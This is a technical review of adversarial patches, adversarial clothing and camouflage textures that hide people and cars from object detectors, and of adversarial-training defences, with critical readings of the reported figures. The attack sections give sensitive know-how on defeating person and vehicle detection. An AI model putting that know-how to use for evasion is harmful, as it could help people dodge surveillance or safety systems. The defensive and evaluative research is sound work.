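AdvPatch is a hiding attack, the physical version of a vanishing attack, while an appearing attack is the physical version of a fabrication attack. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), a survey, credits Song and co-workers with the first physical patches against detectors, which carried out both hiding and appearing attacks with stop signs. Appearing attacks seem easier, because they need only one box above the confidence threshold, while hiding attacks must keep every box on the object below it.

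*DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) combines the two. The attacker optimises a small square patch in the corner of the image to make the detector report the patch as the only object present. One version made Faster R-CNN report only a television in the corner. An untargeted version cut that detector's mean AP on PASCAL VOC from 75.1% to 2.9%.

DPatch hides objects without overlapping them. This can work because a detector's features for one location also depend on the surrounding area, so a strong pattern nearby can change them. Patches that exploit this are called contextual patches, and a defence that repairs only the object's own pixels won't remove them.

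Those DPatch results were only digital. Lee and Kolter point out that they also depended on colours no screen or printer could reproduce, because the optimisation never restricted the patch to valid pixel values. With valid colours and random positions, DPatch only lowered YOLOv3's AP50 on COCO from 55.4% to 39.6%, while Lee and Kolter's own patch lowered it to 13.8%.

Lee and Kolter's attack uses a different loss from DPatch, which optimises its patch towards a false target. They suspect that a detector can mostly match that target by recognising the patch while still detecting everything else. They instead maximised the ordinary training loss on the real objects, which grows most when the detector misses all of them. When they printed their patch and showed it to a webcam, it suppressed detection of nearby objects but often failed on distant ones. They did not report a success rate for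 this physical test.

### From patches to clothing

A patch on the chest stops working when the wearer turns around. Covering the garment with copies of the patch does not fully solve this, because the camera may see pieces of several copies but no complete one. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, call this the segment-missing problem. In their digital tests, AdvPatch lowered YOLOv2's average precision (AP) to 35.2%, but random pieces cut from a tiled AdvPatch left it at 82.7%.

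AdvTexture is a repeating pattern in which every piece works as a patch. The optimisation treats the pattern as if its left edge joined its right edge and its top joined its bottom. It cuts pieces from random positions, including across the joins, and trains each one to lower the detector's scores. Random pieces of AdvTexture reduced the AP to 36.2%, almost as low as with an intact AdvPatch.

Hu and colleagues then had the pattern made into clothes and filmed three people wearing them while turning slowly, two metres from a camera. An attack succeeded in a frame if no predicted box overlapped the person with an IoU above 0.5. Averaged over nine confidence thresholds, the success rate was 74.3% on YOLOv2, 70.1% on YOLOv3, 93.0% on Faster R-CNN and 85.5% on Mask R-CNN. A random texture reached at most 8.7%. The YOLOv3 figure comes from images shrunk to half size, so it may not apply to normal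 use.

The clothes worked almost perfectly from the front and back, but less well from the side, where less fabric is visible. Smaller garments were also less effective, with a success rate of only 28.7% for a skirt compared with 89.3% for a dress. Success also fell with distance, and a texture made for one detector transferred only partly to others.

AdvTexture is garish, so it hides the wearer from the detector but attracts attention from people. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with AdvCaT, a pattern that imitates ordinary camouflage fabric. It has a few fixed colours, each with its own set of control points. A pixel usually takes the colour of the nearest control point, which produces irregular blotches. The attacker can change the pattern by moving the points, but can't freely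 choose the colour of each pixel.

AdvCaT also uses 3D rendering instead of pasting the pattern onto images. In each optimisation step, a program dresses a virtual person in the pattern, stretches the fabric at random, chooses a viewpoint and lighting, and places the figure in front of a photograph. Every stage is differentiable, so the program can adjust the pattern's control points using the gradient of the detector's score. The printed clothes evaded YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR from several angles, and volunteers rated them nearly as natural as everyday clothing.

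The strongest physical result here comes from the same rendering method without the camouflage constraint. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a shirt and trousers that hid the wearer from an undefended Faster R-CNN in 96.06% of frames and also defeated nine defences. In the test, two actors turned in front of a camera, and only boxes with confidence above 0.5 counted as detections. The figure is convincing for a cooperative wearer, a known detector and a fairly controlled setting, but it doesn't estimate how often the clothes would fool a working surveillance system.

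*AdvTiles* (2026) builds camouflage from small learnable tiles, which gives the attacker finer control over local details. It reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors. That figure seems to come from rendered images, with the wearable version as a further check.

### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Naturalistic patches take another route to looking harmless. The attacker starts with a generative model $G$, often a generative adversarial network (GAN), which has learned to turn a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture, for example of a dog. The attacker then optimises the numbers instead of the pixels:

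$$\min_z\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[L_{\text{obj}}(A(G(z),x,t))\right]$$

Every candidate patch is an output of the model, so the patch still looks roughly like a dog as the detector's scores fall. On a T-shirt, it could pass for a normal print. The AdvCaT paper notes that the method doesn't extend well to whole garments, because a shirt covered in dogs' heads is conspicuous.

Restricting the search in this way usually weakens the attack. Shrestha and colleagues tested a related restriction, requiring a roof decal to keep to a plausible printed design with limited colours and detail. With the patch size and training budget held fixed, success against a segmentation model fell from 4.2% without restrictions to 0.1% with all of them. Both figures are low, and a GAN imposes different limits, so the drop may differ for naturalistic patches on people.

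### Patches without access to the detector

All the attacks on people described above use the detector's gradients. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchBandit, an attack that needs only the detector's output boxes and confidence scores. It tries small random changes to the patch, checks which ones lower the score, and combines them into an estimated gradient. It also learns which positions are promising, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls.

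An attack counted as successful if the confidence of the image's top class fell by at least 0.25 and ended at 0.10 or below. In digital tests, PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer detector. The median patch covered 8.3% of the image for YOLOv5 and YOLOS but only 0.9% for Faster R-CNN. A fixed patch covering 14.8% of the image did worse on all three detectors.

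Some of these numbers may be unreliable. The reported confidence drop for Faster R-CNN is only 0.075, which is inconsistent with the success threshold of 0.25. The median number of queries for YOLOv5 is 1,079 in one table and 49 in another. This difference matters a great deal to an attacker if the target limits or logs requests.

The physical evidence is four photographs of a bottle with a printed patch, taken from about half a metre away. YOLOv5 labelled the bottle a chair in one and a television in another. In the other two it still detected a bottle, with a badly placed box and confidences of 0.41 and 0.81. By the success criterion the paper uses for its digital tests, at least those two attacks failed. PatchBandit also fits each patch to one image, so its digital success rates are weak evidence of how well a printed patch would work from many viewpoints.

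### Cars seen from above

Aerial images are a harder test because each car covers few pixels. Du, Chen and colleagues attacked a version of YOLOv3 trained to find cars from overhead in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). They compared patches on the car's roof with patches on the ground around it, and filmed three real cars in a side street and a car park.

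The table compares the digital and physical attacks by how much they lowered the car's objectness score, not by the share of attacks that succeeded. The digital figures average the drop for each car, while the physical ones compare average scores with and without the patch, so small differences between the two mean little.

| Scene and patch position | Digital, optimised patch | Digital, random patch | Physical, optimised patch |
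|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | 71% | 29% | 66–80% |
| Side street, around the car | 81% | 22% | 25–57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 88% | 51% | 25–79% |

The side-street roof patches lost essentially none of their effect between the digital and physical tests. The patches around the car lost much of theirs, probably because it depends on the exact position of the pattern relative to the car. In the car park, the result varied widely between cars. Du and colleagues didn't film cars with random printed patches, so the physical tests can't separate the effect of the optimised pattern from that of covering the roof. This missing comparison matters most in the car park, where the patches had less effect on two of the three cars than a random patch had in the digital tests.

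A lower score also doesn't always hide the car. If the detector's threshold is 0.5 and a car normally scores 0.9, an 80% drop hides it, but a 25% drop leaves it at 0.68.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) repeated the digital part of Du and colleagues' study with similar results. It reuses their physical figures, so it is not a second real-world test. In the new digital results, the choice of measure affected which patches appeared more effective. Patches around the car lowered objectness more than roof patches did (85.5% against 72.6%), but roof patches lowered mean AP slightly more (from 56.2% to 6.0%, against 7.5% for patches around the car). Simulating rain, fog and snow during optimisation made the patches less effective by objectness but more effective by AP. A random roof patch alone cut AP to 20.0%.

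### What printable inks change

The non-printability score normally uses a generic list of colours. Shrestha and colleagues instead printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and restricted the patch to the colours their printer produced. The printed colours were about 46% less saturated than the requested ones. They then compared patches optimised with the measured colours against patches optimised with an idealised set.

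The tests used simulated aerial views and four detectors. The attacker had full access to RetinaNet, while Faster R-CNN, FCOS and YOLOv8n were used to test whether the attack transferred. Between 2.9% and 6.8% of attacks succeeded. A decal of the same size without an optimised pattern made the detectors miss 1.1% to 4.9% of the vehicles, and the optimised pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points. Over repeated runs, the measured inks made the attack clearly weaker on FCOS and YOLOv8n but stronger on three of six segmentation models, so limited ink doesn't reliably protect a detector.

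Altitude had a much larger effect, at least on the segmentation model that Shrestha and colleagues examined most closely. The attack's success rate fell from 69.1% at 19–30 metres to 3.6% at 50–63 metres. From higher up, each camera pixel averages a larger area of the decal, so the fine parts of the pattern disappear.

Roof patches can work better against detectors than these weak results suggest. The decal had to resemble a plausible design, work on several vehicles and fool both a segmentation model and RetinaNet. Du and colleagues imposed fewer restrictions and optimised their patches for the particular scene they attacked.

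Shrestha and colleagues also photographed printed decals on two die-cast model cars, at distances scaled to match the simulated altitudes. None of the 21 attacks on RetinaNet succeeded. They calculate that the true success rate is probably below 13.3%, which doesn't rule out the 12.1% they found in simulation. That limit is too low because it treats the 21 pairs of photographs as independent, although they came from only seven camera poses. Counting each pose as one trial raises the limit to about 35%.

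## Adversarial training of detectors

A defender can apply adversarial training to a detector by replacing the classifier's loss with the detection loss. For an image with K objects, the min-max problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\ell_i^{\text{label}}+\ell_i^{\text{box}}\right)\right]$$

where $y$ now includes the true boxes as well as the labels, and the detector computes both losses on the attacked image $x+\delta$.

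The outer step, which updates the model's weights, is the same as for a classifier. The inner step, which finds the perturbation, is ambiguous because a real attacker may maximise only the classification loss or only the localisation loss. The gradients of the two losses can also push the same pixel in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) looked for this conflict in SSD, an early one-stage detector. An attack on either loss harmed both labels and boxes, which makes sense because both depend on the same backbone. But the gradients of the two losses differed in size and often in direction. When they attacked one image many times from random starting points, the label attacks and the box attacks produced two groups of adversarial examples that only partly overlapped.

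### Which loss to maximise

Zhang and Wang's solution, which later papers call MTD, avoids mixing the two gradients. It makes two attacked copies of each training image, one by raising the label loss and the other by raising the box loss. Each copy starts from a random point within the budget and takes a single step of size ε. The trainer then computes the total loss on both copies and keeps the worse one. If the label attack produces a label loss of 5 and a box loss of 1, and the box attack produces 2 and 3, the detector trains on the label attack, because 6 is more than 5. (Li and colleagues write the rule slightly differently, with the larger of the two losses chosen for each object.)

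Class-aware robust adversarial training (CWAT), from Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, deals with a different imbalance. In a photograph of nine people and one dog, nine of the ten terms in the sum concern people, so the attack may barely affect the dog and the detector learns little about defending it. The problem is common because, as the review *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) notes, datasets such as COCO contain far more people than most other things. CWAT gives each object a weight $w_i$ that depends on how many objects of its class are in the image, and maximises

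$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\left(\ell_i^{\text{label}}+\ell_i^{\text{box}}\right)$$

With a weight of one divided by the class count, for example, the nine people together would matter as much as the dog.

### Reusing gradients to cut the cost

MTD uses single-step attacks partly to save time. Free adversarial training (FreeAT), from Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, saves time in another way. The backward pass that gives the gradient for the parameters can also give the gradient for the pixels at little extra cost. FreeAT uses both:

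$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_d(\theta,x+\delta)$$

$$\delta\leftarrow\text{clip}\left(\delta+\varepsilon\,\text{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L_d(\theta,x+\delta)\right),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\right)$$

Here η is the learning rate, both gradients come from the same pass, and "clip" is the same projection as in PGD. Training repeats these updates m times on each batch of images and carries the final perturbation over to the next batch. It runs for m times fewer epochs to keep the total computation close to that of ordinary training.

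For classifiers on CIFAR-10, raising m from 2 to 8 increased accuracy under attack from about 34% to 47% but reduced clean accuracy from 91.5% to 86.0%. With m = 10, both were slightly lower than with m = 8.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used FreeAT on Faster R-CNN with an adversarially pre-trained backbone. With m = 2, the detector had an AP50 of 75.7% on clean images and 25.7% under a label attack. With m = 4 the scores were 69.7% and 32.2%, and with m = 6 both were lower. Full adversarial training with ten PGD steps had scores close to those for m = 4, at 68.9% and 32.4%, but took about ten times as long.

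*Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that the original "free" method still needed more than ten hours to train a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, while ordinary training can take minutes.

### Separate filters for clean and attacked images

MTD and CWAT each use one set of parameters for both clean and attacked images. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, argued that this is why adversarially trained detectors do so badly on clean images. In their tests on PASCAL VOC, an ordinary SSD scored 77.5% on clean images and one trained with MTD scored 48.0%.

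One experiment tested for a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones. An adversarially trained detector was trained for a few more steps on one kind of image, and the change in its loss was measured on the other. Training on clean images raised the loss for most attacked images, and training on attacked images caused a larger increase for most clean ones.

They also compared the gradients from clean and attacked images, and treated any strong correlation as interference. That interpretation is doubtful, because a positive correlation means that a small step that helps with one kind of image also helps with the other. Only negative correlations indicate a conflict, and they found some in the first few layers.

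Their detector, RobustDet (also called AARD), has a small extra network called a discriminator, which examines the image and outputs M probabilities $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_M$. Each convolution layer has M sets of filters $W_1,\dots,W_M$ and combines them for that image:

$$W(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi_m(x)\,W_m$$

Clean and attacked images pass through different filters. During training, the detector must also reconstruct the clean image from its internal features, which discourages it from relying on features the attack has changed. Dong and colleagues reported accuracy on clean images comparable to an ordinary SSD's and an AP50 of 41.5% under a label attack, which would nearly remove the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

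### Testing with smaller steps

Li and colleagues tested all of these methods on PASCAL VOC with a budget ε of 8/255. Their three white-box attacks maximised the label loss, the box loss or CWAT's weighted sum of the two. Each attack took 20 PGD steps of size ε/4, whereas the earlier evaluations had used a single step or PGD steps as large as the whole budget. For comparison, they included plain adversarial training, which uses attacks that maximise the unweighted sum. All the backbones had ordinary pretraining. The table gives AP50 in per cent.

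| Detector and training | Clean | Label attack | Box attack | Weighted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| SSD, plain adversarial | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| SSD, MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| SSD, CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| SSD, RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, plain adversarial | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
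| Faster R-CNN, MTD | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, CWAT | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |

Adversarial training clearly helps, but the choice of loss makes little difference. On each detector, plain training, MTD and CWAT are within two points of each other in every column. This may be because the label loss dominates the sum, in which case all three methods train on fairly similar perturbations. The label attack did about twice as much damage as the box attack, and Dong and colleagues found that label attacks raise their own loss much more than box attacks raise theirs.

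RobustDet did slightly worse under attack than an undefended SSD when Li and colleagues re-evaluated it. They used the released code and parameters and the same budget as the original evaluation, and changed only the step size.

The step size affects whether the discriminator recognises an attack. With ε = 8 and steps of 8, the first step changes nearly every pixel value by 8, for example from 120 to 112 or 128. The discriminator recognises such large changes easily. With steps of 2, the attack can adjust the image gradually, and Li and colleagues found that several small updates easily evaded the discriminator. The detector then presumably applies the filters it learned for clean images, which have no particular resistance to attack.

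RobustDet scores almost the same as an ordinary SSD on both clean and attacked images, which fits this explanation. Its good clean accuracy and its lack of robustness probably have the same cause. The discriminator is also a neural network, so a white-box attacker can fool it along with the rest of the detector.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still repeats the original result that RobustDet is better than MTD and CWAT on both clean and attacked images, but this is true only of the scores from the weaker test.

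### The cost in clean accuracy

Plain adversarial training lowered Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 on PASCAL VOC by 21.9 points. Robust ImageNet classifiers lose about 8.5 points of clean accuracy on average, at half the perturbation budget. Detectors seem to lose more clean performance, although AP50 and accuracy are different measures.

The smaller budget isn't the main reason for the difference. Li and colleagues also trained three detectors on COCO with a budget of 4/255, again with ordinary backbones. Clean AP50 fell from 62.2% to 41.2% for Faster R-CNN, from 60.9% to 35.6% for FCOS, and from 61.9% to 44.8% for DN-DETR, a successor to DETR. Under the label attack, all three scored about 18%. Performance dropped most on small objects. On COCO's stricter AP, the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN kept about half of its clean score on large objects under attack but less than a third on small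 ones.

When Li and colleagues trained for ten times as long on PASCAL VOC, robustness improved slightly and then levelled off. The initial weights made more difference. The 58.5% in the table came from a detector already trained on clean VOC images. When adversarial training started from a backbone pretrained only on ImageNet, clean AP50 was 44.6% and AP50 under the label attack was 15.7%.

The conflict Dong and colleagues describe between learning from clean and attacked images may explain part of the accuracy lost in adversarial training, but the loss can't be the same for every training setup. Li and colleagues improved accuracy on both kinds of images by more than ten points by using an adversarially pre-trained backbone and changing a few training settings.

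### Training on ready-made attacks

Winter and colleagues trained detectors on the attacks from their benchmark instead of making new ones at every update. They fine-tuned COCO-trained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN models on VOC images that already contained perturbations. This is a looser form of adversarial training than solving the min-max problem, because the attacks don't change as the detector improves. But it allows the use of slow attacks such as OSFD, which would be impractical to remake for every batch.

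The table gives the AP50 of YOLOv3 after different kinds of fine-tuning. OSFD here means the version made on YOLOv3. EBAD at ε = 50 distorts the image severely.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA (ε = 30) | EBAD (ε = 50) | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA (ε = 30) | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
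| EBAD (ε = 50) | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD (ε = 50) | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Robustness to one attack only partly transferred to others. Training on OSFD, which disrupts boxes and labels together, worked well against CAA, but training on CAA or EBAD, which target labels, left a gap of 16 to 20 points under OSFD. Training on PhantomSponges worked poorly, probably because that attack adds the same perturbation to every image.

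The mix of OSFD and EBAD worked best overall. Compared with OSFD alone, it gained 11.3 points against EBAD and lost only 0.2 against OSFD. Results for Faster R-CNN were similar, with a gain of 10.6 points and a loss of 1.6. Mixing OSFD with CAA helped less, so combining attacks with different aims seems useful, although EBAD's larger perturbation (ε = 50) may also contribute.

Winter and colleagues also varied the share of attacked images, and concluded that it is best to attack all of them. The evidence for this depends on the attack and the detector. When they reduced the share of CAA images from 100% to 25%, YOLOv3 gained only 2.0 points on clean images and lost 30.0 under OSFD, which is a bad bargain. But with OSFD images, Faster R-CNN got most of the benefit from a small share:

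| Share of OSFD images | Clean AP50 | AP50 under OSFD made on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.4 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 77.8 | 58.0 |
| 50% | 76.6 | 63.3 |
| 75% | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| 100% | 74.5 | 67.4 |

Someone who expects few attacks might reasonably stop at 25%. The results for YOLOv3 are less orderly. Its clean AP50 was 71.8% when half the images were clean and 73.5% when none were, so differences of a point or two between these models may be due to chance.

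### Were the test attacks remade?

The AP50 of 68.9% that Winter and colleagues report under OSFD is much higher than the 19.0% that Li and colleagues measured for plain adversarial training, at a similar perturbation budget (OSFD changes pixel values by at most 7 levels at its own resolution). The two figures are comparable only if Winter and colleagues made new test perturbations against each defended detector. They write that they tested the defended models "against the same set of attacks" as in their benchmark, but don't describe remaking the images.

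The results suggest that the retrained detectors were tested on old adversarial images, made before the retraining. The YOLOv3 trained on EBAD at ε = 50 scored 68.7% on clean images and 70.0% under EBAD at ε = 10. EBAD adjusts its perturbation using the victim's loss, so perturbations tuned to this detector would probably not have raised its accuracy. The detectors trained on OSFD and on the mix also scored slightly higher under some attacks than without any.

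After fine-tuning only on clean images, the detector's AP50 under EBAD at ε = 10 rose from 22.0% to 48.7%, even though it had no defence. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the closer match between the training and test photographs. Reusing perturbations made before fine-tuning would also explain it, because fine-tuning changes the parameters that the perturbations were designed to exploit.

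The 68.9% therefore probably measures attack transfer from the undefended YOLOv3 to the defended one. That is still useful, because an attacker may well have the public version of a detector but not a company's fine-tuned copy. However, it is weak evidence about an attacker who has the defended model, and it is not enough to conclude that training on OSFD and EBAD is better than the methods Li and colleagues tested.

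### Training with very few images

All of these detectors were trained on thousands of labelled images. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) wanted to protect a car detector against patches on car roofs, but had only 780 labelled images, all from one camera above a side street. Adversarial fine-tuning on this data was highly unstable and gave bad results in every setting, though they didn't publish the scores.

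Their alternative, ARMOR, uses no attacks during training. It blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes, so the detector has to learn from the cars themselves, and puts a patch of random pixels in the middle of each car. The detector trains first on ordinary images, then on blacked-out ones, and finally on a mixture of the two. The last phase is necessary because a detector trained on black backgrounds can learn that anything not black is a car. AP on clean images was only 0.64 after the second phase, and the third restored it to 1.00.

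Wang and colleagues mainly report the detector's average confidence on real cars. Against a patch optimised with knowledge of the defence, YOLOv3's confidence was 0.14 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.62 with ARMOR. Random patches alone gave 0.25, so most of the gain came from blacking out the background. Against a printed patch on a real car, made without knowledge of the defence, confidence was 0.38 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.75 with ARMOR.

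ARMOR's advantage depends heavily on this choice of measure. Under the patch that cut the ordinary fine-tuned detector's confidence to 0.14, that detector still had an AP of 0.95, compared with 0.97 for ARMOR. The cars still scored higher than almost everything else in the scene, so lowering the confidence threshold would have recovered most of them. This might not work in a scene with more objects that resemble cars.

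Wang and colleagues also tried several variations of the attack. The most effective started from a random pattern instead of an existing patch and reduced ARMOR's average confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold of 0.50. The defence also lowers confidence in poor conditions. With motion blur and no attack, ARMOR's confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary fine-tuning.

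## Whether robustness learned in classification carries over to detection

When Li and colleagues adversarially trained Faster R-CNN from an ordinary backbone, it reached an AP50 of only about 19% under the label attack on PASCAL VOC. Adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers are freely available, so a defender could use one as the backbone instead.

A robust backbone might improve the detector's accuracy on clean images. It might make the detector robust even if the defender fine-tunes it only on clean images, which would take almost no extra compute. Or it might help only if the detector also gets adversarial training. Researchers have tested all three possibilities, with very different results.

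### Accuracy on clean images

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reused ordinary and robust ImageNet classifiers for other tasks and measured only clean accuracy. The robust classifiers were less accurate on ImageNet but often more accurate on the other tasks. When the network was frozen and only a linear classifier was trained on its features, the robust models got 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and the ordinary ones 81.3%. When the whole network was fine-tuned, the robust models got 98.7% and the ordinary ones 97.7%.

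One study fine-tuned Faster R-CNN from robust ResNet-50 backbones, twelve on VOC and three on COCO, and from one ordinary backbone on each dataset. The best robust backbone beat the ordinary one on both datasets. Picking the best of twelve favours the robust backbones, although they also did better in general.

Other results are less favourable. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) fine-tuned four of the same released models on COCO and found that clean accuracy fell as the budget used in adversarial training rose. Awais, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *FROD*, trained RetinaNet on VOC and got a clean AP50 of 59.6% with a robust backbone, compared with 64.8% with an ordinary one.

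These findings are compatible if mild adversarial training improves the features and strong adversarial training removes detail that the detector needs. Salman and colleagues found a similar pattern in classification, where the best ℓ2 budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other datasets. A defender who wants strong robustness may therefore not get the improvement in clean accuracy.

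### Ordinary fine-tuning erases the robustness

The experiment by Awais and colleagues also directly tests whether robustness survives ordinary fine-tuning. They trained the two RetinaNets on clean images with the usual settings, then attacked the label loss with ten PGD steps at 8/255. AP50 was 0.39% with the robust backbone and 0.01% with the ordinary one, so almost none of the robustness carried over.

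The usual settings retrain three of the backbone's four blocks. The loss on clean images doesn't measure whether features stay stable under small changes to the input, so training can replace robust features with fragile ones that fit the new data better. Awais and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting of robustness.

Awais and colleagues got much better results with two changes. They retrained at most one block, and they let the averages in the batch normalisation layers update. These layers rescale features using averages measured over the training images, which detector code often freezes at their ImageNet values. The table gives AP50 in per cent for RetinaNet on VOC.

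| Backbone and fine-tuning | Clean | Label attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, three blocks retrained | 64.8 | 0.01 |
| Robust, three blocks retrained | 59.6 | 0.39 |
| Robust, at most one block retrained, averages frozen | 64.1 | 10.2 |
| Robust, at most one block retrained, averages updated | 67.1 | 20.3 |

The first two rows probably also differ from the others in some unlisted setting, because an ordinary RetinaNet scores 75.2% on clean images in the paper's main comparison. That wouldn't change the conclusion that simply swapping the backbone fails.

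A score of 20.3% is surprisingly good for a detector that never saw an attacked image during its own training. In the same test, a RetinaNet trained with CWAT got 22.4% under attack and only 51.3% on clean images. (The paper's text describes FROD as outperforming CWAT under attack, but its figures put FROD slightly behind.)

I expect a longer attack to hurt FROD more than CWAT, though, because going from one attack step to ten cut FROD's AP50 from 49.8% to about 20%, and CWAT's only from 32.5% to 22.4%.

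 The published comparison stops at ten steps, so the near-tie with CWAT is provisional.

A second version, FROD-DAT, adds adversarial training near the end. The detector trains on clean images for 30 epochs and then on single-step attacks for the last 20. Throughout, an extra loss penalises the backbone for drifting away from a frozen copy of the robust original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}=\sum_{l}\left\|f_\theta^{\,l}(x)-f_{\theta'}^{\,l}(x)\right\|$$

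Here $f_\theta^{\,l}(x)$ is the output of block $l$ in the backbone being trained, and $f_{\theta'}^{\,l}(x)$ is the output of the same block in the frozen copy. This version scored 64.8% on clean images and 25.2% under attack, and took about twice as much computation as ordinary training. The penalty did little without the attacks, as detectors trained with it on clean images alone scored below 10% under attack.

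Yamada and Otani also report that adversarially trained networks don't transfer their robustness to detection, but they tested the detectors on 15 synthetic corruptions, such as blur, noise and snow, rather than on adversarial attacks. Among their four robust backbones, the one trained with the smallest adversarial budget resisted corruption best on ImageNet and worst on COCO, so corruption robustness on ImageNet is a poor guide to corruption robustness in detection. Adversarial training may still have helped, because the backbones trained with larger budgets lost a smaller share of their accuracy on COCO.

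Their other experiments are consistent with forgetting. A lower learning rate, which makes parameter updates smaller, reduced the share of accuracy lost to corruption but also lowered clean accuracy.

### Adversarial training from a robust backbone

Li and colleagues keep the adversarial training but start it from a ResNet-50 backbone that Salman and colleagues had adversarially trained on ImageNet. They then train the whole detector with FreeAT (m = 4). They use the AdamW optimiser, which adapts the update size for each parameter, and set the backbone's learning rate to a tenth of the rate for the rest of the detector. They leave all other settings at the detector's defaults.

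On VOC at 8/255, the recipe raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 19.0% to 32.2% under the label attack and from 40.3% to 51.8% under the box attack. Clean AP50 rose from 58.5% to 69.7%. SSD gained less under the label attack, rising from 20.7% to 25.2%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to image size, since their SSD uses 300 by 300 pixel images and their Faster R-CNN uses 1000 by 600.

Most of the gain in robustness came from starting the backbone with robust weights instead of ordinary ones. With the older optimiser and the full learning rate, this change alone raised Faster R-CNN to 29.0% under the label attack and 64.7% on clean images. The new optimiser and a lower backbone learning rate together added another 3.2 points under attack and 5.0 points on clean images.

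FROD, which takes less compute, allows a rough comparison. Its Faster R-CNN had almost the same clean AP50, 69.6%, but scored only 16.9% under the label attack, even though that attack had half as many steps. The two projects differ in other settings too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that adversarially training the detector is still worthwhile, especially since FreeAT takes little compute.

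Adversarial training on ImageNet takes about three or four times as long as ordinary pretraining, but a defender can skip it by downloading a public model trained this way. Longer training on detection data, which did little for ordinary backbones, didn't help the new recipe either. Doubling the schedule raised clean AP50 by 0.4 points but lowered the score under each of the three attacks by about one point, although the paper describes the result as a modest gain.

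Li and colleagues conclude more broadly that the backbone matters more for robustness than the parts specific to detection. If they are right, a more robust classifier should produce a more robust detector, fine-tuning should preserve the robustness the classifier learned, and changing the detection head should make little difference.

### Do more robust classifiers make more robust detectors?

The table gives AP50 on COCO, first on clean images and then under the label attack at 4/255. The percentages in the first column are the classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet under a standard set of strong attacks. ConvNeXt-T is a newer convolutional network about the size of ResNet-50.

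| Backbone | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 41.2 / 18.6 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 44.8 / 18.4 |
| ResNet-50, robust (36.4%) | 49.3 / 25.5 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 49.1 / 27.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T, robust (44.4%) | 52.9 / 29.8 | 51.4 / 29.5 | 51.6 / 28.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T, robust (48.8%) | 55.4 / 32.4 | 53.8 / 31.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

Robust pretraining of ResNet-50 added 6.9 to 9.3 points under the label attack. The benefit was less consistent under the box attack, where FCOS gained 10.5 points and DN-DETR only 0.2.

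Replacing the robust ResNet-50 with the best ConvNeXt-T added another 4.3 to 6.9 points under the label attack. This comparison alone is weak evidence that robustness carries over from classification, because ConvNeXt-T is a different architecture and might simply be better for detection.

The two ConvNeXt-T rows are a cleaner test because they share an architecture and differ only in their adversarial training on ImageNet. Detectors using the version that was 4.4 points more robust on ImageNet scored 2.2 to 3.1 points higher under attack. Some of this gain reflects better detection in general, since clean scores rose too. But Faster R-CNN also kept a slightly larger share of its clean AP50 under attack, 58% compared with 56%.

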